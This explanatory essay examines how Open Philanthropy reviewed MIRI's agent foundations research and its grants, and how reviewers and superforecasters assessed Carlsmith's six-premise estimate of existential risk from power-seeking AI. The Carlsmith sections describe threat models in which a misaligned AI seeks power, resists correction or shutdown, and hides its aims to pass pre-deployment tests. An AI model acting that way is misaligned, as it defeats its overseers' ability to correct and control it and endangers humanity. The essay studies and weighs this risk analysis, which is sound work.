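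Daniel Dewey, who ran Open Philanthropy's work on AI risk, independently spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's agenda, including many conversations with its staff. At the end, he, Beckstead, Karnofsky and the advisers met for a day to compare their impressions.

Three of the papers had two external reviewers each. A fourth had only one, because Open Philanthropy struggled to find anyone with the right background. The fifth result had no external reviewers because MIRI had not written it up and wanted to keep it confidential. Only Dewey and Christiano reviewed it, after a presentation in person. Open Philanthropy published nine reviews of the three finished papers, without the reviewers' names. MIRI's staff read Open Philanthropy's account of the grant before it was published.

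### What two of the papers were for

One of the papers, *Inductive Coherence*, by Scott Garrabrant and three colleagues, was about how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved. Most people would say there is a one-in-ten chance that a very distant decimal digit of pi is a 7. Ordinary probability theory does not allow this answer, because the digit follows from the definition of pi, and a statement must be at least as probable as anything that implies it. The probability must therefore be 1 if the digit is a 7 and 0 if it isn't. An agent that fully obeyed the theory would have to know the answer to every calculation before doing it.

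Garrabrant and his colleagues described an algorithm that takes a statement and an amount of computing time and returns a probability. As the time increases, the probability settles on a final value, and these final values obey the usual laws of probability. This alone would be a weak guarantee, because the algorithm might produce nonsense for a very long time first. The researchers therefore also required the probabilities to fit certain logical relationships along the way. For example, if two claims are known to be incompatible, their probabilities should add up to no more than 1, even while nobody knows whether either is true.

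The other paper, *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL*, by Benja Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, was about software that checks proofs. For example, a program might be allowed to rewrite its own code but never to overwrite a particular file. Before installing a new version of itself, it requires a proof that the new version will also leave the file alone. But the new version will have to check proofs about its own successor, so the program needs to rely on a proof checker much like itself. Gödel's incompleteness theorems rule out the simplest solution, since a consistent logical system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency.

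In Fallenstein and Kumar's approach, each program relies on a slightly weaker assumption than the program that approved it. The assumptions concern how many of certain enormous infinite sets exist. A system that assumes there are ten such sets can show that whatever follows from assuming nine is true. A program that starts with ten can therefore approve a successor that relies on nine, which can approve one that relies on eight, and so on. Specialists already knew that such sets could be used this way. The new part was working software that builds the whole series in a general-purpose logic and proves that each step is sound.

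Soares argued that any very capable AI will have to reason about calculations it can't finish, including calculations about itself, and that nobody had even a basic theory of how to do this well. He used logic because it was the best tool available for stating such problems precisely; MIRI did not expect future AI systems to be theorem provers.

### What the reviewers found

The published reviews appear in Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016). The theorem-proving paper received the most favorable review. Its external reviewer estimated that about 20 people in the world had the background to begin such a project immediately, and that one of them could finish it in well under a year. The reviewer found the paper exceptionally well written and called its results an important milestone. The main criticism was that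 Fallenstein and Kumar had not tried their method on an actual self-updating program, so it might fail at a larger scale in ways that are hard to foresee.

Two advisers reviewed the same paper. One thought it was the most impressive MIRI work they knew of, but rated it "less promising than usual" as safety research because they expected AI systems to reason mostly by rules of thumb. The other also doubted that the problem would arise in practice, but considered the work about as promising as other safety proposals. Splitting the question was useful here because a single overall grade would have hidden that people who admired the paper doubted it was needed.

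The external reviewers of the coherence paper were less enthusiastic. One saw no reason to prefer the paper's choice of properties. The algorithm's running time was also enormous, and this reviewer suspected that nobody could ever calculate how close its current answer was to its final one. The other wanted natural examples in which the algorithm gave sensible probabilities and earlier methods did not. To gauge the paper's difficulty, Open Philanthropy had also asked how long a graduate student or a specialist would need to produce comparable results, but neither reviewer gave an estimate.

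The adviser who reviewed the coherence paper raised a safety objection that the professors did not. The paper guarantees good reasoning eventually, but a real system has to stop reasoning and act. A system that met the paper's standard might still be certain of something false when it acts, while a weaker reasoner that accounted for its own limits might be safe.

The third finished paper, on online learning, was about forecasting the results of longer and longer calculations, whose answers arrive later and later. Garrabrant, Soares and Jessica Taylor showed that, under strong assumptions, a forecaster can eventually match the best predictor available to it. One external reviewer thought any competent graduate student could derive the main results in "a day or two". The other thought an expert would need a couple of weeks, and another month or two to write up a correct argument. This second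 reviewer had found errors in the proofs that were probably fixable but left the result unestablished. One reviewer knew of no other work on unlimited delays, while the other listed earlier papers that already covered some cases.

So two qualified people read the same paper, answered the same questions, and gave estimates that differed by a factor of at least ten. But both estimates were low. Soares later said the proof had taken less than a week.

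### The graduate student and the grant

Open Philanthropy concluded that both groups found the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive", with the theorem-proving paper as a notable exception. A fourth paper, an unfinished draft by Vadim Kosoy, got very mixed reviews. The advisers generally did not think solving MIRI's problems was crucial for reducing the risks of advanced AI, though some thought it could help. They agreed strongly that the work was especially unlikely to be useful if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years.

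Open Philanthropy also asked the advisers how much work the papers represented in total. It summarized their discussion by comparing the output to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. This became the best-known line of the review, but it is less reliable than the individual reviews because it came from a conversation among the advisers. It is also hard to reconcile with the external reviewer's opinion that only about 20 people could have begun the theorem-proving project immediately.

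In *Why I'm donating to MIRI this year* (2016), Owen Cotton-Barratt called the comparison "bemusingly unfair". He knew the mathematics doctoral students at Oxford, and he thought the papers might match the output of some of the most talented. He also thought the reviewers had given too little credit for stating a problem precisely, after which the solution may be easy. Steinhardt replied that the reviews had examined this, and pointed to passages on whether MIRI's definitions fitted the problems they were meant to capture. Cotton-Barratt largely accepted the point. By his account, the remaining disagreement was over how to treat work whose value its creators cannot explain clearly. He was inclined to give MIRI the benefit of the doubt, whereas Open Philanthropy suspected that there might not be much to explain.

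Because of its reservations, Open Philanthropy decided against a grant of about $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have let MIRI hire four to six more researchers. It instead gave $500,000 for one year, with a strong chance of renewal. Many of its reasons for giving this grant had little to do with the papers. MIRI had drawn attention to the problem of giving AI the right goals when few others were discussing it, and had inspired or helped people who now did useful work. Its staff had also put a lot of time into the review, and Open Philanthropy thought they deserved something for taking part.

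Open Philanthropy said it could have made a case for any figure between nothing and $1.5 million a year, and chose the one that best signalled its attitude. Donors who saw only the amount could easily have misread the grant, because it was MIRI's largest to date but came from a funder that remained unconvinced by MIRI's main activity.

### MIRI's replies

MIRI described the reviews as generally negative and the criticisms as reasonable. Soares answered 24 passages, and his replies help to show which criticisms held up. He agreed that the proofs in the online-learning paper were "a bit lax", and Taylor posted clarifications. But the reviewer who found the errors had also asked why the paper did not use a standard forecasting method that gives more weight to predictors that have done well. Soares replied that the paper contained an example designed to show how that method fails. The example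 groups events into batches that share a single coin toss, and the forecaster learns the result only when the batch ends. If the coin comes up heads, a predictor that always says heads scores well on the whole batch, and the standard method starts giving it more weight.

Some of Soares's other replies showed that the reviewers were applying a standard MIRI did not accept. When two reviewers complained that the coherence algorithm was impossibly slow, he wrote that MIRI was not looking for practical algorithms. The existing theories of ideal reasoning cannot run on any computer, so an algorithm that could run in principle was progress. He also agreed that neither the coherence paper nor the online-learning paper was very interesting alone. MIRI was interested in the pair because one paper's method respected logical relationships, the other's learned from statistical patterns, and the obvious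 ways of doing each interfered with the other.

Yudkowsky had objected to the test before the reviews began. He thought that useful ideas in AI safety would have simple cores that any reviewer could imagine having thought of, and that a difficult proof was usually a sign that MIRI was still confused. If so, asking how hard a result was to get would favor the wrong papers. This is a fair criticism of one question on the form, but accepting it would also mean excusing work that is easy because it is trivial. Someone still has to judge whether a simple idea is a good one. That was the advisers' job, and they were mostly unconvinced.

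MIRI's most general objection was that outsiders lacked the context to see why its problems mattered. Dewey's 100 hours were the best test of this. He had worked with MIRI before, had a background in AI safety research, and had plenty of access to its staff, yet he remained unpersuaded. Gregory Lewis, commenting on MIRI's fundraising post, argued that if MIRI could not convince Dewey, it had little hope of convincing the wider field. He thought MIRI was more likely to be working on the wrong problems, or doing research that wasn't very good, than to have reasons too deep to explain.

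Soares took much of the blame for Dewey's reaction. Dewey had asked which specific AI failures would occur if designers did not understand MIRI's problems, and Soares had tried to answer when he should have said that MIRI did not choose its problems that way. Halfway through, Dewey wrote a summary that revealed many misunderstandings. If this account is right, the 100 hours tested Soares's explanations as much as the ideas. A commissioner could find such misunderstandings earlier by having the reviewer write out the subject's case in the first week and the subject correct it.

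Christiano's opinion gives the objection some support. Of the advisers, he had thought about these topics the longest, and he tended to be the most optimistic about MIRI's work. Open Philanthropy suggested that he might understand it better than the others did. But people who spend years on a subject usually found it promising at the start, so he may have been optimistic before he knew much about it.

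### Predicting the verdicts in advance

Before sending out the papers, Beckstead asked Soares and Yudkowsky to predict the verdicts and to say which ones Open Philanthropy should find informative. He also invited them to tell him if the exercise was a waste of time. Soares gave probabilities for a bad, "meh" or good response to each paper, but warned that he had not thought hard about the numbers.

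A simple way to score such a forecast is to measure how surprising the outcome was, in bits. An outcome with probability *p* has a surprise of log₂(1/*p*) bits, so a 50% chance gives 1 bit and a 25% chance gives 2. The table scores the forecasts for the external reviews that Open Philanthropy published. Sorting the reviews into bad, lukewarm and good takes some judgement.

| Paper | Forecast: bad | Forecast: lukewarm | Forecast: good | External response | Surprise |
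|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 20% | 60% | 20% | Lukewarm | 0.74 bits |
| Online learning | 35% | 57% | 8% | Bad | 1.5 bits |
| Theorem proving | 25% | 65% | 10% | Good | 3.3 bits |

The total is about 5.6 bits. Someone who knew nothing about the papers and gave each outcome a one-in-three chance would have scored about 4.8 bits, which is slightly better. Three papers are far too few to show that Soares was a poor forecaster, and his largest error was to underrate his own organization's work. But the numbers only weakly support MIRI's statement that the reviews were mostly in line with his predictions.

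Some of his written comments were more accurate. He expected reviewers of the online-learning paper to complain that it ignored obvious simplifications from that field, and they did. But he also wrote that he would be quite surprised if reviewers found serious technical flaws, and one reviewer found several in the same paper.

Recording a forecast makes it harder for either side to change its story afterwards. Without one, MIRI could have cited good reviews as expert approval but dismissed bad ones as coming from people outside its field. Open Philanthropy could have treated the lukewarm reviews of the coherence paper as a surprise, even though Soares had told it to expect them.

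But a very surprising verdict can be rather weak evidence of whether the research is valuable. The strength of the evidence depends on the likelihood ratio, which compares the verdict's probability if the research is valuable with its probability if it isn't. Soares gave a single figure for each verdict that blended the two. Suppose, for example, that he thought MIRI's research equally likely to be valuable or not, and that a good review of the theorem-proving paper had a 12% chance if the research was valuable and an 8% chance if it wasn't. The average is 10%, so a good review carries 3.3 bits of surprise, but its likelihood ratio is only 1.5, which raises the chance that the research is valuable from 50% to 60%.

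According to Open Philanthropy, MIRI predicted that reviewers were unlikely to be impressed without much more discussion than they had time for, and that this would probably be so whether or not MIRI had made substantial progress. If MIRI was right, a lukewarm review was about as likely with substantial progress as without it (a likelihood ratio close to 1), and Open Philanthropy learned very little from it. If MIRI was wrong, it had found a way to discount a fair verdict before hearing it. The reviews would be lukewarm in either case, so they cannot show whether MIRI was right.

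The exchange also didn't settle which reviews would count. Soares had meant that the papers were weak evidence of MIRI's technical ability unless someone at MIRI explained them. According to his comments on the fundraising post, Open Philanthropy thought he meant that the professors' reviews would be weak evidence but the advisers' reviews would still be informative. It then gave the advisers' reviews significant weight, which surprised MIRI, and Open Philanthropy was surprised that MIRI hadn't expected this.

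Soares did name one verdict that would have been hard to explain away. He said he would be very surprised if an adviser understood precisely why MIRI cared about probabilities for unproved statements, understood the coherence paper, and still thought the paper irrelevant to the problem. None of the published reviews gave that verdict, and the adviser who reviewed the coherence paper thought they had very possibly misunderstood the result. A commissioner that wants a forecast to do more than prevent hindsight should ask for more statements like Soares's, and for a pair of probabilities instead of one.

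### Logical induction and the 2017 grant

The fifth result, which no outside academic had reviewed in 2016, became the basis for a much larger grant. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) combines the strengths of the coherence and online-learning papers. It treats a reasoner's probabilities as prices in a stock market. Each mathematical statement has a share that pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a probability of 50% means that anyone can buy or sell the share for 50 cents. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no trader can make unlimited profits from its prices by using a reasonably fast strategy and risking only limited losses.

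Suppose the reasoner keeps pricing "this digit of pi is a 7" at 15 cents for digits too distant to calculate. A trader could sell one share for each digit and pay out $1 on about a tenth of them, earning an average of 5 cents a share indefinitely. A logical inductor must not be exploitable in this way, so its prices must approach 10 cents. Similarly, if the prices of incompatible statements add up to more than $1, a trader can guarantee a profit by selling a share in each. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that an algorithm meeting this standard exists and that many other desirable properties follow from the standard. They also called the algorithm "ultimately impractical", because it uses computing resources inefficiently and they could give only poor guarantees of how soon its probabilities become good.

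In October 2017 Open Philanthropy granted MIRI $3.75 million over three years. MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017) explains that the $1.25 million a year was half of a conservative estimate of what MIRI could usefully spend, and that the money was conditional on MIRI raising the other half elsewhere. The increase came sooner than Open Philanthropy had expected, mainly because a machine learning researcher interested in AI safety had reviewed logical induction very positively. At least one close adviser and the field generally regarded this researcher as outstanding.

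Open Philanthropy may have learned from new evidence, or it may have kept looking until it found someone who approved. It said that it had previously been unable to find anyone with similar qualifications who was as excited about MIRI's research, which suggests that it had tried. As with the commissioner who hires three reviewers and publishes any approval, the review is weaker evidence the more people the funder asked. If each researcher had a 30% chance of writing a glowing review of valuable work and a 10% chance otherwise, getting at least one glowing review would have a likelihood ratio of 3 if the funder asked one researcher, but only about 1.5 if it asked ten. Open Philanthropy did not report how many people it had asked.

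Several facts suggest that Open Philanthropy was learning. The reviewer was judging a new result, which MIRI had told Open Philanthropy in 2016 was more impressive than its earlier work. Open Philanthropy had said then that it was reserving judgement until it could read the finished paper, and that it would probably give more if the case for the research became stronger. It also reported the evidence against its decision, admitting that the balance of its advisers' opinions still left it sceptical. It concluded only that MIRI's research had a "nontrivial chance" of turning out to be extremely valuable. One well-informed enthusiast's opinion is decent evidence for that, though not for the claim that the research is probably valuable.

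Outsiders had much less information for judging the grant than in 2016. When a philosopher of science asked for the reasoning behind it, Open Philanthropy replied that it did not have permission to share the reviewer's identity or reasoning. In *How effective and efficient is the funding policy of Open Philanthropy*, the philosopher objected that the grant was seven times the size of the first one but had a far shorter justification. The philosopher added that no peer-reviewed journal had published *Logical Induction*, and that a panel of experts would have been more objective than one person. Open Philanthropy could have answered much of this by sending the paper to the professors who had reviewed the earlier papers. Praise from a reviewer who had been unimpressed by the coherence paper would have been far harder to attribute to the choice of reviewer.

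The new review was also mainly about the research's technical quality, which had not impressed the professors. It was weaker evidence that the research would make AI safer, and the advisers were still unconvinced of that. Part of the increase was unrelated to either question. Open Philanthropy had by then made several other grants in AI safety, so it worried less that a large grant to MIRI would look like an outsized endorsement. The new annual amount was also within the range it had considered defensible in 2016.

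Lewis had bet Carl Shulman $1,000, at even odds, that Open Philanthropy's next evaluation of MIRI's research would not be more favourable. He lost, and at Shulman's request the money went to MIRI. Lewis took the result as a sign that MIRI was doing better than he had thought. But the bet was about Open Philanthropy's opinion, so he would also have lost if that opinion had changed because of selection.

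### What became of the agenda

Open Philanthropy's later grants relied less on technical review. According to its *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2019), it gave MIRI a further $2,652,500 that year, and a committee set the amount by combining its members' judgements. Open Philanthropy saw the basic pros and cons much as before. In 2020 it gave another $7,703,750. These grants brought its general support for MIRI from 2016 to 2020 to about $14.6 million, but the only detailed reviews it ever published were the nine from 2016.

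MIRI itself ended the programme. In June 2024 it announced that Garrabrant and the rest of the Agent Foundations team would leave to work as independent researchers. By then MIRI was trying to persuade policymakers and the public that governments should shut down development of the most advanced AI. Abram Demski, who had worked on the coherence paper, wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024) that MIRI had eliminated the team as part of this change of strategy, leaving him out of a job.

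The advisers' warning about deep learning has held up so far. Ten years into the 20-year period they considered, the most capable AI systems all rely on it. It is harder to say whether the research was therefore of little use. In a discussion of MIRI's (2025) fundraiser, an employee, speaking personally, called the team "a slam dunk at the time" and said that many of its ideas had become foundational to how people in AI discuss agency. Such influence on researchers' thinking would be a real achievement, but the advisers had doubted that the work would make actual systems safer. The team's closure doesn't prove the advisers right either, since MIRI was changing its whole strategy.

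The advisers' judgement also depended on how much time was left. A reader of MIRI's newsletter (2024) asked why an organization that wanted to halt AI development would stop supporting this research, when a halt would be meant to gain time for such work. If governments did stop development for decades, the advisers' condition would no longer hold, and they would lose their strongest reason for doubting the agenda.

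## Choosing reviewers: the published reviews of Carlsmith's report on AI risk

In 2016, Open Philanthropy could look for computer scientists to review MIRI's papers, but it had no obvious pool of experts for the broader argument that Joe Carlsmith, one of its own analysts, wrote up in 2021. Carlsmith argued that advanced AI systems may permanently take power from humanity. His argument draws on computer science, economics, politics and ethics, and no profession covers them all. Open Philanthropy also had more at stake than in 2016, because a panel that found the risk negligible would have cast doubt on its reasons for funding any AI safety work.

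### Six premises

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) starts from the observation that power is useful for almost any goal. A system that plans ahead can achieve more of its goals if it has money and computing power and nobody switches it off. If its goals differ from what its designers intended, it has a reason to resist correction, and a capable enough system might succeed. The idea that agents with very different goals will all pursue power because it is useful to them is called instrumental convergence.

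Carlsmith estimated the probability that power-seeking AI will cause an existential catastrophe (human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's potential) by 2070. He split the claim into six premises and estimated the probability of each assuming the earlier ones were true, so he could multiply the six to get the overall probability.

| Premise | Probability, given the earlier premises | Running product |
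|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that beat the best humans at tasks that confer power, make plans, and understand how they could gain power | 65% | 65% |
| 2. People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
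| 4. Some systems in use seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The third premise is the least obvious. Carlsmith thought it would be very hard to build a useful system that would never seek power in unintended ways, whatever the situation. But a company only needs a system that behaves well in the situations it meets, and he expected tests to expose many dangerous systems before release. A dangerous system would have to look attractive to deploy anyway, perhaps because it hid its aims or because its owners took a known risk to keep up with competitors.

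He doubted the next two premises largely because "warning shots", smaller failures, might lead people to fix the problem or ban the technology. A trillion dollars of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, would be far less severe than the end of human control.

Carlsmith told readers to treat his 5% estimate as very tentative. With low and high estimates for the premises, the overall probability ranged from about 1% to about 40%. He also noted that he mostly discussed the subject with friends and colleagues, who were heavily selected for worrying about it. By May 2022 his own estimate had risen above 10%.

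### The reviewers and their answers

Open Philanthropy invited some reviewers because it expected them to have well-developed objections to the report, as either too gloomy or too hopeful. It invited others to see how thoughtful people from different backgrounds would react. It found a few more by telling the Global Priorities Institute, a research centre at Oxford, that its staff were welcome to contribute.

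Open Philanthropy's *Alignment report reviewer questions* asked reviewers to summarize the argument, then give their objections and rough probabilities. Carlsmith offered to answer questions by email or on a call. Reviewers returned the form to Nick Beckstead, who planned to show Carlsmith their answers. They could send Beckstead private comments separately, including criticism they didn't want Carlsmith to see, but Beckstead had guided the project and so had some stake in it himself.

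Asking a reviewer for a summary takes little effort and can catch misunderstandings like Dewey's about MIRI. One reviewer, Ben Garfinkel, wrote a long summary, and Carlsmith could confirm that it matched what he meant apart from a few details.

Carlsmith published most of the reviews, many with his replies, in *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, along with a table of the probabilities. Of the 12 reviewers in the table, five held academic posts: the philosophers Ben Levinstein, Christian Tarsney, David Thorstad and David Wallace, and a computer scientist listed as Anonymous 2. The other seven were Garfinkel, Soares of MIRI, Leopold Aschenbrenner, Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Neel Nanda, and a software engineer on an AI research team, listed as Anonymous 1.

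| Reviewer | 1. Possible | 2. Incentives | 3. Hard to align | 4. Major damage | 5. Loss of power | 6. Catastrophe | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% |
| Anonymous 2 | >99% | 50% | – | >80% | far below 1% | far below 0.1% | <0.001% |
| Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% |
| Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% |
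| Wallace | 10% | 80% | 30% | 95% | 75% | – | 2% |
| Anonymous 1 | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2% |
| Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% |
| Nanda | 65% | 50% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 98% | 9% |
| Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 90% | 12% |
| Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% |
| Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65% |
| Soares | 85% | 100% | 90% | 95% | 95% | 100% | >77% |

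The six figures for Soares are quick guesses from his written review. His total comes from a shorter version of the argument, whose three premises he put at 85%, 95% and 95%.

Thorstad's total is about 230,000 times smaller than Carlsmith's, mostly because of two premises. His 0.1% for the third premise accounts for a factor of 400, and his 0.5% for the fifth accounts for a factor of 80. With Carlsmith's figures for those two, Thorstad's total would be about 0.7%. Thorstad doubted that any loss of power would be permanent, and he thought the report lacked the positive argument it needed for instrumental convergence. He pursued the second objection in an academic paper, *What power seeking theorems do not show*, which examines mathematical attempts to prove that agents with many different goals would seek power, including one that Soares had co-written.

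Soares disagreed with Carlsmith on the same two premises, but in the opposite direction. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, he argued that few AI failures would be bad enough to alarm the world without being bad enough to end it, because a small gain in ability could make a system far more dangerous. He also expected the world to waste any warning it got. Covid-19 had been a $10 trillion warning about pandemics, he wrote, and he bet that governments would not even stop research that makes viruses more dangerous. Carlsmith found the example fairly compelling, but pointed to Chernobyl and Three Mile Island, much smaller disasters that had provoked strong reactions.

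Aschenbrenner took the hopeful side in this dispute. He compared a misaligned AI to China, which he called a very misaligned agent with the brainpower of 1.4 billion people, and said competition usually keeps such agents in check.

Wallace and Anonymous 1 both arrived at a total of 2%, but they disagreed about how likely the individual premises were. Wallace thought the systems would probably not be possible by 2070. If he had used Carlsmith's 65% for that premise, his total would have been 11%, twice Carlsmith's. Anonymous 1 thought the systems were very likely to be possible by then, but that people would probably prevent major damage. With Carlsmith's figure for major damage, Anonymous 1's total would have been about 15%.

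Separate probabilities also let readers update old reviews without commissioning new ones. AI has advanced so quickly since 2021 that the low figures for the first premise now look wrong. Setting that premise to 100% for every reviewer raises the median total from 2.8% to about 10%. This correction is rough, since reviewers might have changed their other figures too if they had known how soon such systems would arrive.

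### How the choice of panel changes the answer

The median estimate is 2% for the five academics and 9% for the other seven reviewers. A commissioner who wanted a low or high number could have got it by inviting only one of these groups, even with every reviewer answering sincerely.

The split into two groups is a judgement. Garfinkel is the hardest to place, because he was then researching the governance of AI at Oxford. Counting him as an academic changes the medians to 1.2% and 19.5%. Academics can also have ties to AI safety. Levinstein, for example, had published a defence of functional decision theory with Soares. And the academics disagreed widely with one another, so it is hard to predict a reviewer's conclusions from their profession.

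The reviews were also written at different times. Open Philanthropy added Lifland's in October 2022 and Levinstein's in July 2023, after two years of rapid progress in AI. The median estimate in the first ten reviews was 2%. An academic economist wrote another review but declined to make it public in the same format. Leaving it out hardly affects the median, which would have been between 2% and 3.5% whatever the economist's estimate.

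The panel included four named philosophers but no named professor of computer science, and a reader of the published reviews was surprised by the lack of mainstream machine learning researchers. Carlsmith replied that he would like to see more reviews from them, but that he had not made it a priority to find out how they in particular reacted. This is reasonable for some premises, since knowing how to train a neural network doesn't give someone special authority on how governments respond to disasters. It is harder to defend for the first and third premises, which concern what AI developers will be able to build and control.

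Readers' reactions may also influence what reviewers write. One commenter "guffawed" at Thorstad's total and told people to practise calibrating their probabilities. Another replied that very low probabilities are fine in principle, since anyone who divides their belief among millions of possibilities must give some of them tiny probabilities, but still thought some of the figures were ridiculous. A future reviewer whose real estimate was 0.00002% might find it more comfortable to write 0.5%.

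The median is a poor estimate of expert opinion because the reviewers were few and chosen for very different reasons. The panel is more useful as a source of objections. Garfinkel, for example, made a point that readers could not infer from his 0.4% estimate. He observed that a network of thousands of people built the International Space Station, and suggested that many specialized AI systems might work together in a similar way. If so, the danger might come from how people connect the systems, and studying how institutions go wrong could be more useful than comparing AI to a human mind. Carlsmith called this point important and useful.

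Garfinkel was also unsure what would count as humanity permanently losing power, and asked about a world in which software copies of human minds run everything. Carlsmith replied that the answer would depend partly on whether those copies count as human and on how deliberately people had handed over control. This ambiguity affects everyone's estimates, because reviewers who imagined different outcomes were assigning probabilities to different things. Open Philanthropy also warns in its table that Anonymous 2 may have misread the last premise.

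### The multiple-stage objection

Several reviewers doubted that multiplying six probabilities was a good method. People are reluctant to sound too certain, so they may give each premise something near 50%. Soares pointed out that *n* such premises produce a total of about 1/2ⁿ regardless of the subject, which is 1.6% for six premises and 12.5% for three. Carlsmith's 5% lies between these, and Soares worried that it mostly reflected the number of steps, a problem known as the multiple-stage fallacy.

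The premises are also less independent than they look. Anyone who learns that the first three came true should perhaps become much more confident in the rest, because they have learned something about how the world works. Reviewers may fail to imagine this properly when they give figures for the later premises.

Carlsmith had anticipated some of this and included a version with three premises, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, which also multiply to about 5%. But he admitted that this was weak reassurance, because he had become used to thinking in terms of the original six premises. He also argued that some claims, such as a prediction that you will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark eats you, do need many things to happen, so their probabilities should be multiplied.

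Soares answered that survival might also require many things to happen. He suggested that humanity might need at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem, and a competent research culture. Someone who gave these conditions probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60% would put the chance of survival at only 22.5%. Carlsmith replied that humanity might not need all three to survive. They therefore disagree about whether survival or catastrophe is the default outcome.

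Lifland made the related complaint that Carlsmith's premises encourage readers to ask whether a particular system will cause a disaster, when safety may require that nobody ever releases a dangerous one. If ten developers each had an independent 10% chance of releasing a dangerous system, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 65%.

The reviews provide a small test of the objection. Garfinkel was surprised that his figures came to 0.4%, and said he would have predicted "closer to a couple percent". Kokotajlo's multiply to 44%, but he gave a total of 65%, partly because of this objection. Soares's six guesses multiply to 69%, below the 77% he got from three. Each gap is in the direction the objection predicts, but the gaps don't show which number is right. A direct guess may be too high if a vivid story makes someone overlook how many things must go wrong, and multiplying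 would then correct it.

In *Dissolving AI Risk*, Bates pointed out another effect of multiplying uncertain figures. If two premises each have a probability of either 5% or 95%, and nobody knows which, the average for each is 50% and the average product is 25%. But in three of the four possible combinations the product is below 5%, and in the fourth it is about 90%. The average can therefore be very different from the typical case, even when both are calculated correctly. Someone deciding how much to spend on prevention needs the average, while someone who wants to know how dangerous the world probably is might prefer the typical case. A commissioner should tell reviewers which one it wants.

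### The superforecasters

In 2023 Open Philanthropy tried a different kind of reviewer, superforecasters, who are selected for a record of accurate predictions, mostly about the near future. It recommended a $231,000 contract with Good Judgment, a company that organizes them. The money paid for reviews of Carlsmith's report and separate forecasts about when artificial general intelligence would arrive and how dangerous it would be.

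The 21 superforecasters first worked alone, filling in almost the same form as the earlier reviewers. The form had one new question, on whether multiplying their figures gave a different answer from estimating the total directly, so the multiple-stage objection had at least changed the next commission. Good Judgment then put the questions on a platform where forecasters could challenge one another, and collected final updates in May 2023.

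| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecaster median, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Possible | 65% | 80% |
| 2. Incentives | 80% | 90% |
| 3. Hard to align | 40% | 58% |
| 4. Major damage | 65% | 25% |
| 5. Loss of power | 40% | 5% |
| 6. Catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| Product of the six | 5.1% | 0.2% |
| Stated total | about 5% | 1% |

The superforecasters were twice as pessimistic as Carlsmith about the first three premises taken together, but they thought the last three, given the first three, were about 50 times less likely than he did. They expected powerful systems that are hard to align, and also expected people to contain them. This breakdown is much more useful than a 1% estimate alone, because both sides can see what to argue about.

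The gap between 1% and 0.2% could arise without a mistake, because the medians for different premises can come from different people. Suppose three forecasters give two premises probabilities of 20% and 90%, 90% and 20%, and 20% and 20%. The median for each premise is 20%, and multiplying the medians gives a total of 4%, although two of the three forecasters' own answers give 18%. Some superforecasters may also have thought the multiplied figure was too low. A commissioner can avoid the ambiguity by calculating each reviewer's total before taking a median.

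The panel's separate forecasts did not fit well with its others. It gave a 40% chance of artificial general intelligence by 2070, but had given 80% to the systems in Carlsmith's first premise. Carlsmith noted that the two kinds of system have different definitions, but was unsure that this justified so large a gap. If artificial general intelligence did arrive by 2070, the panel put the chance of an existential catastrophe from losing control of it by 2200 at 6%.

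### Carlsmith's response

Carlsmith said the result had moved him only a little. The written arguments had not persuaded him, and he was unsure how far to trust superforecasters' numbers on long-range questions without persuasive arguments behind them. He had also already taken into account that many thoughtful people considered the risk lower than he did. He thought the sixth premise was largely an ethical question, and he saw less reason to defer to forecasters on ethics.

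The doubt about long-range questions is reasonable. The superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that resolve quickly, and this one will be hard to score even in 2070. Scott Alexander made a similar point in *The Extinction Tournament*, a post about the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. If humanity survives, someone who gave a 0.4% chance of extinction will have done hardly any better than someone who gave 3%, because the likelihood ratio is only about 1.03 (99.6% divided by 97%).

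The point about ethics explains little of the disagreement. Replacing the panel's 40% for the sixth premise with Carlsmith's 95% raises the product only from 0.2% to 0.5%. Most of the gap comes from the fourth and fifth premises, which are predictions about events.

If Carlsmith expected the panel's estimates to be lower than his, he could reasonably lower his own only slightly, as long as the opposite result would have raised it by more. Suppose he started at 10% and thought there was an 80% chance that the panel would come out well below him. If a similar or higher figure from the panel would have raised his estimate to 14%, a low figure should reduce it only to 9%, because 80% of 9 plus 20% of 14 is 10. Carlsmith acknowledged this reasoning and said he had become somewhat more sceptical of his own view. But he hadn't written down a forecast beforehand, so nobody can check what he expected.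 Open Philanthropy had asked MIRI for such a forecast in 2016.

Carlsmith's weakest reason was that the written arguments did not persuade him. As he recognized, much of the skill in forecasting may lie in judging how heavily to weigh considerations that everyone already knows, and this skill may not show up in a written argument. Authors also tend to find criticism of their own work unpersuasive. The funder would have learned more by asking someone who had not written the report how far its own estimate should move.

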